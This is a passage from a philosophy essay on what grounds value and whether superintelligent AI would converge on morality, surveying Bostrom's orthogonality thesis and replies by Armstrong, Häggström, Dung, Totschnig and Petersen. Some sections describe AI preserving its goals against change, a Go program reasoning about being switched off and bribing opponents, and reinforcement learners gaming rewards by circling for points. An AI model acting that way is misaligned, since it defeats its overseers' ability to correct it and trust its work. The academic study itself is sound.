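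Mogensen argues that consciousness alone isn't enough by describing an animal fixed to the sea bed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. He doubts that the animal matters much more than the unconscious organism growing beside it. He and Niikawa share an intuition about Vulcans but explain it by different features, so they would probably disagree about this animal.

Mogensen describes Artemis as autonomous partly because her judgments about value are reasonably accurate. We would already have to know what is valuable to check whether a real robot meets this condition, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find what grounds value by looking for autonomous agents. Mogensen claims only that his conditions are sufficient for autonomy, so a weaker set might avoid the problem.

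Mogensen also considers whether an autonomous agent could be a "zombie", a being that behaves just as we do but has no experiences. Chalmers thinks it is at least reasonable to believe that zombies don't matter morally. Mogensen tentatively suggests that there may be no autonomous zombies, because rational belief may require consciousness. For example, some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain can guess where an object is without any experience of seeing it, and they don't seem justified in believing that it is there. If Mogensen is correct, autonomy matters in its own right, but only conscious beings have it.

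Even agents who agreed that autonomy grounds value might act differently. One might respect autonomous agents, which mostly means leaving them to run their own lives. Another might treat autonomy as Vera treats pleasure and try to produce as much of it as possible. That agent would build as many agents like Artemis as it could, and might interfere with a few existing ones to do so.

### Life, and what physics favours

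Liam can appeal to a thought experiment that Richard Routley published in 1973. The last man on Earth, knowing that he is about to die, painlessly destroys every plant and animal he can reach. Nobody will ever miss them, but many people judge that he does something wrong. Living things can also succeed or fail in their own way. A wilting oak is doing badly whether or not anything feels bad, which is one reason some philosophers believe plants can flourish.

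However, "life" can refer to more than one possible ground of value. If deer are eating the island's heath bare, someone who values each living thing may want to spare the deer, while someone who values ecosystems may want to shoot them.

Tom Regan and Holmes Rolston argued that only realists can say that nature is valuable in itself. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin (2019), in *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?*, agree that only realists can defend nature's *objective* value, but think environmentalists don't need it. An expressivist can care about a forest for its own sake and condemn the last man whatever anyone else thinks of him. That may be enough for a conservation campaign, but it gives us no reason to expect that a visitor from another planet who doesn't already care about forests would come to care by studying one.

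Effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants technology to advance faster, appeal to a physical tendency more general than life. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord (2022), starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". This is roughly the idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy may settle into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. They infer that the universe favours ever larger and more intelligent civilisations, which capture ever more energy. They want to follow this "will of the universe", and don't mind whether the intelligence is biological.

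This proposal has one advantage over Vera's, which is that Nell, who has never felt anything, could discover a thermodynamic tendency as easily as anyone else. If the tendency helped to produce life, it would also help to explain why agents with values exist at all.

But the physics is too weak to support the movement's argument. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but points out that dissipation is only one of four terms in his equation. If a tree and its soil were behind a barrier that only radiation could cross, sunlight would turn into heat whether it landed on leaves or on bare earth, so dissipation would give the tree no advantage, and eventually it would die and rot. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight as the Earth does but has no life. England's result applies to systems that get energy from an outside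 source, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source.

According to the essay, if the tendency were real and strong enough, we would have no choice, just as someone thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't decide whether to fall. If we could resist it, we could ask whether we should. A reader of the original notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. Her cancer does "favour" her death in the physicists' sense, which is only that it makes her death more likely.

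### Tegmark's search for a goal in physics

Physics offers other candidates besides dissipation. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) asked what final goal people could give a superintelligent machine if everything is an arrangement of particles. He thought that a strictly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles should be arranged at the end of time. But physicists don't know that time has an end, and an earlier arrangement will usually not last. A function that scored every possible arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex of them. Most would contain no stars or people, and human preferences are little guide to how good such arrangements would be.

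Tegmark listed quantities that someone could probably define exactly:

- the fraction of all matter that belongs to one kind of organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
- "causal entropy", a measure of how many future opportunities remain open;
- the machine's ability to predict the future;
- the total computing capacity of the universe;
- the total amount of consciousness, if the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi is right that consciousness is integrated information.

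Tegmark didn't think any of these naturally stands out as special. He made a partial exception for consciousness, because on most reasonable definitions of "meaning" a universe without consciousness has none. But if only the amount of consciousness mattered, ten billion people in unbearable pain would be better than nine billion happy ones, which he doubted. Tononi's measure of consciousness makes the problem worse, because a large but very simple grid of logic gates could score higher than a human brain, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

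Tegmark concluded that nobody had yet found a goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Precision matters for his purpose because he was asking what to write into a machine that might take its instructions further than anyone intended. The lack of a precise definition doesn't show that a goal isn't real, since tigers are real and nobody can define one particle by particle. His desirability requirement is more relevant to the selection problem. He counts a goal as desirable only if pursuing it wouldn't eliminate humanity, so he judges each quantity against something he already wants.

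### What consciousness would have to be

Hedonists and Niikawa both need consciousness to exist and to be able to ground value. Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, though they agree that it seems to. Kammerer's *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019) presents them with a dilemma. If they accept that experiences are good or bad because of what it is like to have them, they may have to conclude that no toothache has ever been bad in that way, since they think there is nothing it is like to have one. If they reject this explanation of why experiences are good or bad, they have to explain why it seems so obvious.

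Illusionists agree that when someone with a toothache introspects, she detects a real state, which distracts her, makes her want relief and sends her to the dentist. They think introspection misdescribes this state by presenting it as having a special inner feel. They can therefore still say that the state is bad because it frustrates what she wants. That would move them from Vera's view towards Priya's, and Vera and Priya vote differently about the island.

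Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, extends the challenge to everyone who thinks the mind is physical. He argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance. Introspection seems to reveal an enormous difference between states that feel like something and states that don't. For a materialist, however, both are ordinary physical states of the brain, and the difference between them may be quite modest. If we think consciousness matters because introspection makes it look so different from everything else, and that appearance is misleading, we lose our reason for thinking it matters.

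Whether this works depends on what we thought was valuable. A man who treasures a ring because he believes it is gold loses his reason to treasure it when he learns that it is brass, but not if he treasures it because it was his grandmother's. A materialist could say that she objects to agony because of how it hurts, and never cared whether the hurting was physical. She still has to say what the hurting consists of, and if her answer is partly that people want it to stop, she too has moved some way towards Priya's view.

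Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defends the importance of conscious experience against this argument and a separate argument about indeterminacy. Kammerer (2024) replies in *Sentientism still under threat* that Dung has not removed the threat.

The argument from indeterminacy starts from the possibility that there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature is conscious, just as there is sometimes none about whether a man is bald. Ines and Karl could in principle find out whether crabs feel pain, but if it is indeterminate whether oysters do, no observation would settle it. Suppose that boiling an oyster produces 0.001 units of pain if oysters count as conscious. Boiling a million oysters then produces 1,000 units if they count and 0 if they don't. Two hedonists who had each spent a lifetime studying oysters could draw the line in different places without either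 making a mistake.

A hedonist can answer that value is vague too, so boiling the oysters is neither clearly bad nor clearly harmless. That seems reasonable, and it leaves most of her view intact, since agony in humans and dogs is far from borderline. But she would have to give up the hope that everyone who knew all the facts would agree about every case.

Consciousness would stand out more if it weren't physical, because it would be a basic ingredient of the world alongside charge and mass, and the line between having it and lacking it might be perfectly sharp. But outside observers would find it harder to detect, because a physical description of the brain would leave it out. Our reports might be the only way Nell could learn that it exists.

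### Ways of choosing between the candidates

The debate about Vulcans shows the limits of arguing from intuition. People consider a case, reject a theory because they find its implications unacceptable, and look for a better one. This is a sensible way to make moral beliefs more coherent, but it only works on people who share the intuition. If Vera has thought carefully about Vulcans and doesn't mind their deaths, the example gives her no reason to change her mind. Similarly, a Vulcan might be unmoved by examples about pain.

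Looking for the feature that explains the most would not settle which feature grounds value. Each trustee's favourite explains something. Valence may explain why burned animals avoid fires, and preferences explain what people buy. Energy explains far more than either, but nobody proposes maximizing energy for its own sake. Asking which feature best explains people's judgments about value would teach us a lot about people, including why they care so much about pleasure, but the same method would give a different answer for a species with a different history.

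Another test for any proposed source of value is whether we would follow it if it required something terrible. Suppose that morality really did come from rules carved on stone tablets, and someone uncovered a command to torture babies. Would you obey? The question comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy. We can also ask an accelerationist whether he would want a tenth of the population kept in torment if physicists proved that this would help civilisation capture more energy.

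Believers usually answer that the source would never command torture. If they are confident of this only because torture is obviously wrong, they knew it was wrong before they consulted the source, and they are using that knowledge to judge the source.

Vera has a better answer. If badness just is painfulness, then asking what she would do if pain were good is like asking what she would drink if water contained no hydrogen. But on her view, torture can still be the right choice. Suppose a victim loses 1,000,000 units of happiness while two million spectators gain 1 unit each. The total rises by 1,000,000, so Vera should let the torture continue. If she refuses and adds a rule against it, she is correcting her theory by a value she already held. She can consistently accept the result, but most people will take it as a reason to reject her theory.

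This test doesn't show that there is nothing to discover. We would reject a thermometer that read higher in ice than in boiling water, because people could tell hot from cold before they had thermometers. They used those rough judgments to build instruments, then used the instruments to correct the judgments. For example, a metal railing can feel colder than a wooden one even when a thermometer shows that both are at the same temperature. Perhaps our moral intuitions are a similar rough starting point.

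However, creatures with different skins would end up with equivalent thermometers, because ice melts and mercury expands the same way for all of them. Caligula could apply the tablet test as carefully as we do, and he would throw out every source that forbade torture. Nobody has found anything in ethics that corrects his starting point and ours in the same direction, as melting ice corrects the temperature judgments of creatures with different skins.

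### Eklund's alternative concepts

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund raised a problem that remains even if moral realism is true. Suppose that Vera comes from a people who use "good" for whatever is pleasant, and Liam from a people who use it for whatever helps ecosystems thrive. Both peoples use the word to decide what to do, to praise and to blame. The dispute over Moral Twin Earth was largely about whether two such groups would mean different things by it. Eklund asks what follows if they do and what each group says is true.

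Vera's people then correctly say that the donkey sanctuary is "good", and Liam's people correctly deny it, because they use the word for a different property. Asking which property ought to guide action raises the same problem, since the two groups also mean different things by "ought". Each group truly says, in its own sense of the word, that everyone *ought* to use its concepts. If there is a further question about which concepts are really the right ones, neither group seems to have words for it.

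Many realists want the world itself to favour one way of valuing things over others. Eklund calls this "ardent realism", and it requires more than a community having true beliefs about what it calls "good". One way to support it would be to argue that a word's role fixes what it refers to, so that any two words that settle what to do in the same way must refer to the same property. Vera's people and Liam's people would then have been talking about the same property all along, and at least one group would be wrong. Eklund takes this idea seriously but doesn't claim to have established it. It would still require an explanation of how the role selects a property, since the four trustees could use "good" in the same role and apply it to four different things.

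### How scientists choose between theories

A realist can reply that scientists also argue about which theory to accept. When Antoine Lavoisier proposed that burning things take up part of the air, many good chemists went on believing that they give off a substance called phlogiston. Observation alone did not settle the question, so chemists had to weigh simplicity, coherence and fit with what they already believed, and they could reasonably disagree. Their disagreement did not show that there was no fact about what happens when charcoal burns.

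Much of this carries over to ethics. The trustees' disagreement doesn't show that no feature grounds value, and they may start from the judgments they have. They can also use facts to rule out some proposals, such as the claim that physics guarantees ever more intelligent life. Simplicity may count against a view with ten separate goods, but it does little to help us choose between Vera's and Cosima's views, which have one each.

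Evidence settled the dispute in chemistry. Metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are giving something off. The comparison with the trustees fails here because they make all the same predictions, so they can't look for a result that would settle their dispute.

A closer parallel is the debate over how to interpret quantum mechanics. Some interpretations make the same predictions about every experiment anyone can carry out, and physicists have argued about them for about a century. Many still believe that one interpretation is true. So a realist can consistently believe that one feature grounds value, even if no observation would ever reveal which. But physicists can build the same laser despite their disagreement, whereas the trustees' disagreement affects what they should fund, because they want four projects and have money for only one.

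## Whether knowing what is good makes an agent pursue it

Suppose the four trustees learn that Vera was right that only pleasure is good in itself. Cosima checks the argument and accepts it. She could still vote for the pattern machine, because she has loved intricate patterns all her life, and people can go on loving something after learning that it is worthless. The trustees would then have the same beliefs about value but different final values.

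Much of the recent debate about agents like Cosima concerns AI, because engineers might build a machine with a final goal that no human has ever had.

### Skill at reaching goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to have a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

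Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In this sense, a bank robber who plans well is more intelligent than one who plans badly, whether or not robbing banks is good. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. This man could also plan perfectly. Parfit considered him irrational, and Bostrom takes no side on that but says the man needn't be unintelligent.

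The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, Cosima's new belief about pleasure will change her vote only if she already wants to promote whatever is good. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He says that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack some faculty it needs to understand them. It might also have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs.

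The narrow definition suits Bostrom's purpose of predicting what powerful machines would do. It also makes the thesis easier to accept. Someone who thinks every fully rational agent would be moral can still agree with Bostrom if they also think an agent can be very good at getting what it wants without being fully rational.

### Possible agents and likely ones

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the slightly narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complicated to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He avoids the debate about moral realism and asks instead how someone could build such an agent.

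One of his arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it gets, but which no real computer could run. He imagines a similar agent that has some strange goal and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve that goal as well as possible. If the agent would succeed, then such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies this has to say that for some goals every designer would fail, including a human society with a million years and huge resources.

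Another argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligence (a system that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task) that accurately answers questions about the world. An ordinary villain could ask the oracle what different actions would lead to, then take the one that best served his goal. Together they would act like a superintelligence with the villain's goal. This is probably Armstrong's strongest argument, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. A believer in convergence could reply that a system clever enough to be an oracle would come to care how people used its answers, and would refuse to help villains. But they would have to believe this about every possible system that predicts well, including one that has no goals and only produces forecasts.

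Armstrong also points out that builders with bad goals would try to stop their machine from becoming moral if they thought this might happen. All machines would converge on the same values only if every such builder failed. And if people often fail to give machines the goals they intend, these accidents might make machines' goals more varied.

These arguments concern what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws this distinction. High intelligence may be compatible with almost any motivation, but it doesn't follow that every motivation is about equally likely to accompany it. According to the essay, Armstrong argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

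Armstrong accepts that particular teams will build real AI systems and aim at a small part of the space of goals, and he treats his thesis mainly as a warning to them. The thesis could still be true if 999 of every thousand highly intelligent agents came to care about suffering and one didn't. His arguments therefore count heavily against the claim that all intelligent agents must come to share the same values. Someone who expects most of them to do so can accept the arguments, but has to explain why the exceptions would be rare.

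### From moral realism to a moral machine

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes conditions under which a superintelligence would have to act morally:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which ones are true.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth acts on it.

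Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but can't rule it out. He accepts that if it is true, we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to stop maximising paperclips. He also notes that if hedonism is the true morality, the machine might replace us with some arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure than we do.

The third condition is much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, which requires only that moral judgements produce some motivation. A man who judges that he ought to visit his lonely aunt may want to go but want to watch television more. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that many internalists make an even weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. That claim might not apply to a superintelligence, which might be neither.

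Dung grants that the argument has some popular support. He reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. They were more divided about internalism, with 41.18 per cent in favour and 44.80 per cent against.

The argument requires both realism and internalism, and these figures don't show how many people accept both. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, between 6.53 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and 41.18 per cent accept both. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 27 per cent. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, which would put the figure below that.

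### The clever amoralist

To give the argument its best chance, Dung assumes that a sincere judgement that you morally ought to do something necessarily motivates you to do it. He argues, using the figure of the amoralist, that even this assumption doesn't help.

An amoralist understands moral theory very well but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. She might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice. Externalists offer her as a counterexample to internalism. Internalists usually admit that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory, or hasn't mastered the word.

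On this view, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how anyone will behave. If a woman eats bacon, we may refuse to call her a vegetarian, but that won't stop her from eating it. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

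Dung's reply also raises a problem for the claim that a superintelligence would *know* the moral truth. If knowing it means being able to state and explain it, a superintelligence could plausibly know it, but the amoralist also knows it and doesn't care. If knowing it requires a sincere judgement that motivates the agent, the amoralist doesn't know it, and we can no longer assume that a superintelligence would. The argument works only if high intelligence brings this motivating kind of knowledge, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

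A realist could instead claim that grasping how bad something is produces a desire to prevent it. This is a claim about how minds work, so Dung's point about what counts as a judgement wouldn't refute it. It has some appeal for one's own pain, since people who burn a hand nearly always want the pain to stop. But Oona knew how badly Piet's ankle hurt and still wanted the morphine for herself.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

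In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrow kind of intelligence. They argue that a machine that could outwit people in every area of life would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

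Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about such machines suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or plan to rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first pair of thoughts but not the second.

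Häggström replies that the program can consider all four. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better when it makes no difference to the number of wins. The program will reject that claim *because* it is intelligent, just as it will reject the claim that the moon is green cheese. If "better" means something else, such as "involves fewer breaches of the Ten Commandments", the program can agree and carry on as before. This makes the line look less arbitrary, because being turned off affects something the program already wants, while breaking a promise may not.

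Müller and Cannon also point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so it would be odd if a more intelligent agent couldn't. Dung agrees that a superintelligence could probably do this, but thinks it would usually have no motive to, because an agent has to judge any change to its final goal by the goal it has now. In a short summary of his paper, Dung gives the example of someone whose goal is for his football team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his present goal. Bostrom calls this motive for keeping one's final goals "goal-content integrity".

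Some exceptions don't involve morality. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

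Dung gives two explanations of why people change their final goals more readily than the argument from present goals implies. The first is that our final goals are really basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to believe, because people who starved themselves to death for a political cause plainly cared about something more than food. The second is that training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning, while human goals may develop differently. This is more plausible, but it means that the argument applies best to agents unlike us.

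### Goals that change with understanding

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects the argument that a rational agent would never change its final goal. Defenders of this argument say that people change theirs only because human minds are muddled. On their view, someone who gives up politics for her family never had a truly final goal. Totschnig admits that this is probably sometimes true. His main objection is that an agent's goals aren't separate from its beliefs about the world.

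An agent's beliefs affect what its goal means. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible is about to turn all the world's paper, and everyone who might use it, into bent wire. It is unclear whether the results would still be paperclips if there were nothing left to clip. More precise instructions would help, but Totschnig thinks they could never remove every ambiguity. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels through a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, so an instruction in metres depends on current theories of light and time. If someone had ordered a machine to collect phlogiston, then once chemists rejected the theory, the machine would have had to decide whether to treat its goal as meaningless or work out what its makers would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry.

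This is a problem for Dung's argument, because an agent can't easily judge a change by its present goal if it doesn't know what that goal now requires. But this problem doesn't show that agents would converge. De Blanc's agents in the corridor also had to translate their goals into new concepts, which made some of their goals more alike and others less alike.

Totschnig is more confident in a second argument. He says that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore keep the goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid by values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but he expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is right.

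This argument treats a goal as something like an order, which we can ask someone to justify. Dung uses "goal" for whatever motivates an agent's behaviour, and people often act on motives they don't think anything justifies. Someone may think stamp collecting is pointless and still spend every weekend on it. A machine could decide that nothing justifies making paperclips and keep making them, unless it already cared whether its goals were justified. People often care about that, and general AI systems might too, but an agent can understand justification without wanting its goals to be justified.

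Even if Totschnig is right, agents might revise their goals and end up further apart. Different agents could find the same values if values come from the objective world, but each might find different ones if values come from its own will. Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser but can't hope to keep a general AI under our control either.

### Agents with unsettled goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that any machine with a complex final goal would start out unsure what that goal was and would have to learn it, because programmers can't specify in advance everything that counts as justice, or even as a paperclip.

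Some numbers show why such a machine might welcome a revision. Say that it has a credence of 0.6 that its goal covers only paperclips that someone could use, and 0.4 that it covers anything of the right shape. It can keep a town supplied with paperclips, which is worth 50 units if only usable ones count and 10 if shape is enough. Or it can melt the town down for wire, which is worth 0 if only usable ones count and 100 if shape is enough. The expected values are

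supplying the town: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34,

melting it down: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.

If the machine can first find out which paperclips count, it can expect 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70. So by its current standards, it should find out before it melts anything.

Petersen describes a dilemma, inspired by Hume, about whether a machine can learn that it should change its final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, whatever supplied the reason seems to have been its real final goal all along, and if it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence among its beliefs and goals, which is a standard for reasoning and not itself a goal. In his example, Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that there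 is no sharp line between finding the means to it and deciding what he really wants.

Petersen then tries to show that coherence would make the machine care about everyone. A machine that can copy and modify itself will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals. It will also see that it carries on the goals of earlier agents, including its human designers. Since there is also no sharp line between their goals and other people's, it will end up looking for a coherent way to serve the goals of all creatures, which is what Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is.

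The step from the designers' goals to the machine's own goals is doubtful. A farmer's daughter may understand exactly why her parents raised her to take over the farm and still become a sailor. Knowing what earlier agents wanted from you is useful, but you don't have to want it too. The lack of sharp lines between agents doesn't help the argument much either. There is no sharp line between relatives and strangers, yet people still leave their houses to their children. Petersen also acknowledges that coherence by itself permits Street's Caligula, who has consistent values and wants to torture people.

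Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. For example, if six independent claims are each 82 per cent likely, the chance that all six are true is about 30 per cent. He also concedes that the argument may not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects of an exact alloy, shape and size as possible.

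Dung's argument from present goals also has little bearing on agents whose goals conflict. Irena wants to finish the novel she has worked on for ten years and to look after her sick father, but she can't do both. Caring less about either goal would help her achieve the other. If neither goal ranks above the other, her present goals give her no reason to prefer one change to the other. Bostrom accepts that people may revise some final goals to make them more consistent. He also mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one because they expect to come to love it.

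Some agents, judging by their present goals, would even have reason to become moral. Bostrom's examples include an agent that wants to become the kind of agent that acts from compassion. Someone might also want to do whatever is good without yet knowing what that is. If value has a ground that such people can discover, they will come to pursue the same things as they learn what is good. But they will converge because they already shared a very abstract final goal, which Cosima, who simply loves patterns, may not have.

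Agents that reason equally well could still settle on different goals. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such paths can end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, they all end at the same point. There might also be a moderate number of end points, and an agent's starting goal would determine which one it reaches.

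### Learning to think and learning to care

Because so much depends on where agents start, it matters how they get their goals. In a 2020 paper that Dung quotes, Railton suggested that the abilities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features might have a common root. If so, a highly intelligent AI might be sensitive to ethical features by default, and engineers couldn't easily remove this sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Part of Railton's evidence comes from research on psychopathy.

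Railton doesn't claim that an intelligent but immoral agent is impossible, so his suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. It could also explain why exceptions would be rare, which someone who expects most agents to converge still has to explain.

Dung objects that the suggestion concerns abilities, while the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals. A confidence trickster on a cruise ship has to notice which passenger is lonely and what would comfort her, and he may notice sooner than a kind person would. The knave Railton discussed used the same sort of skill.

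The objection would fail if some abilities could develop only in agents who cared about the right things. Perhaps nobody learns to understand other people well without first caring about a few of them, and the trickster learned by caring about his mother. Dung accepts that evidence of such a link would undermine the orthogonality thesis, but he thinks current AI gives some reason to expect the opposite. In reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward function and train the system to get better at earning that reward. They can train a sophisticated system to maximise something as trivial as a video game score. Some systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

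But a video game is a limited environment, and Dung leaves open whether an equally pointless reward could teach a system to handle the wide range of complicated tasks a superintelligence would face. If it couldn't, training a system to have such broad abilities would also limit which goals it could have, though those goals might still not be moral ones.

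## What agreement among people and among AI models shows

Philosophers who ask whether knowledge would change an agent's values have mostly had to imagine the agents. Real people and AI systems provide some evidence, but much of it has more than one explanation.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose ten agents each settle on one of two final values, and all ten settle on the same one. If there is a reason to hold that value, and agents like these are sure to discover it, we should expect them all to agree. If there is nothing to discover, and each agent is independently equally likely to settle on either value, the probability that the other nine match the first is 0.5^9, or 1 in 512. The agreement therefore favours discovery by 512 to 1. But if all ten got their values from the same teacher, they would have agreed in either case, so their agreement is not evidence either way.

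The best evidence that facts lead agents to the same values would come from agents who had independent origins and no moral training, and who came to agree as they learned more about the world. If they had agreed from the start, what they learned couldn't explain their agreement. Human beings share an origin and get moral lessons from early childhood, so agreement among them is weak evidence unless their shared origin and moral lessons fail to explain it.

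### Huemer's case from history

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that debunking skepticism fails. He thinks societies around the world have been moving towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is that these values are correct. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting each individual's dignity, and opposing needless coercion and violence.

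He cites changes in many practices. Europe had about 35 murders a year per 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal in every country. Governments used to torture suspects routinely, and conquerors were proud of their conquests. In 1804 Alexander Hamilton, a former US Treasury secretary, died in a duel with the sitting vice president over insulting remarks.

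Huemer thinks moral views have changed far too fast for biological evolution to explain. American segregation laws, for example, ended in the 1960s without a genetic change that made people less racist. He also thinks cultural change needs an explanation of its own, because cultures drifting at random wouldn't have moved in the same direction on slavery, torture, war and votes for women, for centuries and across most of the world.

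Huemer thinks people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp mathematics, but that emotion and upbringing often mislead them. At any time, a few people are slightly less mistaken than those around them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought atheists' oaths were worthless. Once a society has accepted one reform, its next reformers can see the next mistake. Huemer adds that liberal beliefs don't look like the product of bias, because we would expect evolution and culture to lead people to believe that their own group matters most, and liberalism denies this.

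Huemer explains the end of slavery with three premises: slavery is seriously unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. Together these make abolition probable, and he doesn't claim that injustice itself causes anything. However, the main evidence that moral beliefs become more accurate is the history he wants to explain. A historian who thinks moral beliefs tend to follow the interests of whoever is gaining power could make abolition look just as probable.

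### Power, empathy and trade

Cofnas (2019) gives an explanation of this kind in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, drawing on anthropologists who believe that early human bands, like chimpanzee groups, had a dominant male who ruled for his own benefit. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, the others overthrew these males and set up norms of equality, at least among adult men. Farming later brought back hierarchy, because rulers with armies are much harder to overthrow than one strong man. But most people still didn't like being enslaved, beaten or sent to war for someone else's benefit, so they resisted when they could.

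Slavery, torture and dictatorship all harm large numbers of people who would rather be free of them, so the decline of all three may have one cause. This answers Huemer's complaint that rival explanations need a series of coincidences. A belief in equality could also spread despite the bias of rulers, because equality benefits the people they rule, who outnumber them.

Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because concern for animal welfare has grown in many countries even though animals can't campaign for it themselves. Cofnas adds that people who live in safer, less violent societies become more sensitive to violence and empathise more with others. He thinks we evolved empathy regardless of whether it leads us to moral truths. He also discusses Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory that people extend moral concern to outsiders once they stop seeing them as a source of disease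 or attack. Cofnas agrees that perceived threats matter, but points out that men's oppression of women was never due to seeing them as a dangerous foreign tribe.

*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) lists further causes of moral convergence, including socialisation, similar technologies and economies, lessons from history, and norms that help globalising societies cooperate. Two ports that trade with each other need rules about theft and broken contracts, whatever else their citizens value. Hopster also includes reasoning about consistency. A man who hates the enslavement of his own people may notice that he has no good reason to approve of enslaving others. This is a way of learning, and it can make people's moral views more alike even if there is no moral fact to discover, as long as they start from similar values.

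Cofnas thinks convergence on liberal values is about equally likely whether or not those values are objectively correct, so it supports neither realism nor anti-realism. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism. A naturalist like Railton could accept most of Cofnas's history and call the result moral knowledge, but this would persuade only people who already accept Railton's definition of rightness.

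The explanations should predict different outcomes for creatures that can't resist and that people find hard to empathise with, such as crabs. If moral beliefs become more accurate and crabs feel pain that matters, concern for crabs should eventually spread even among people who feel nothing when they look at one. Self-interest and empathy alone wouldn't lead us to expect this. Even if concern did spread, people might only be applying a value they already held to a new fact about crabs, as Ines did when she bought the stunning equipment.

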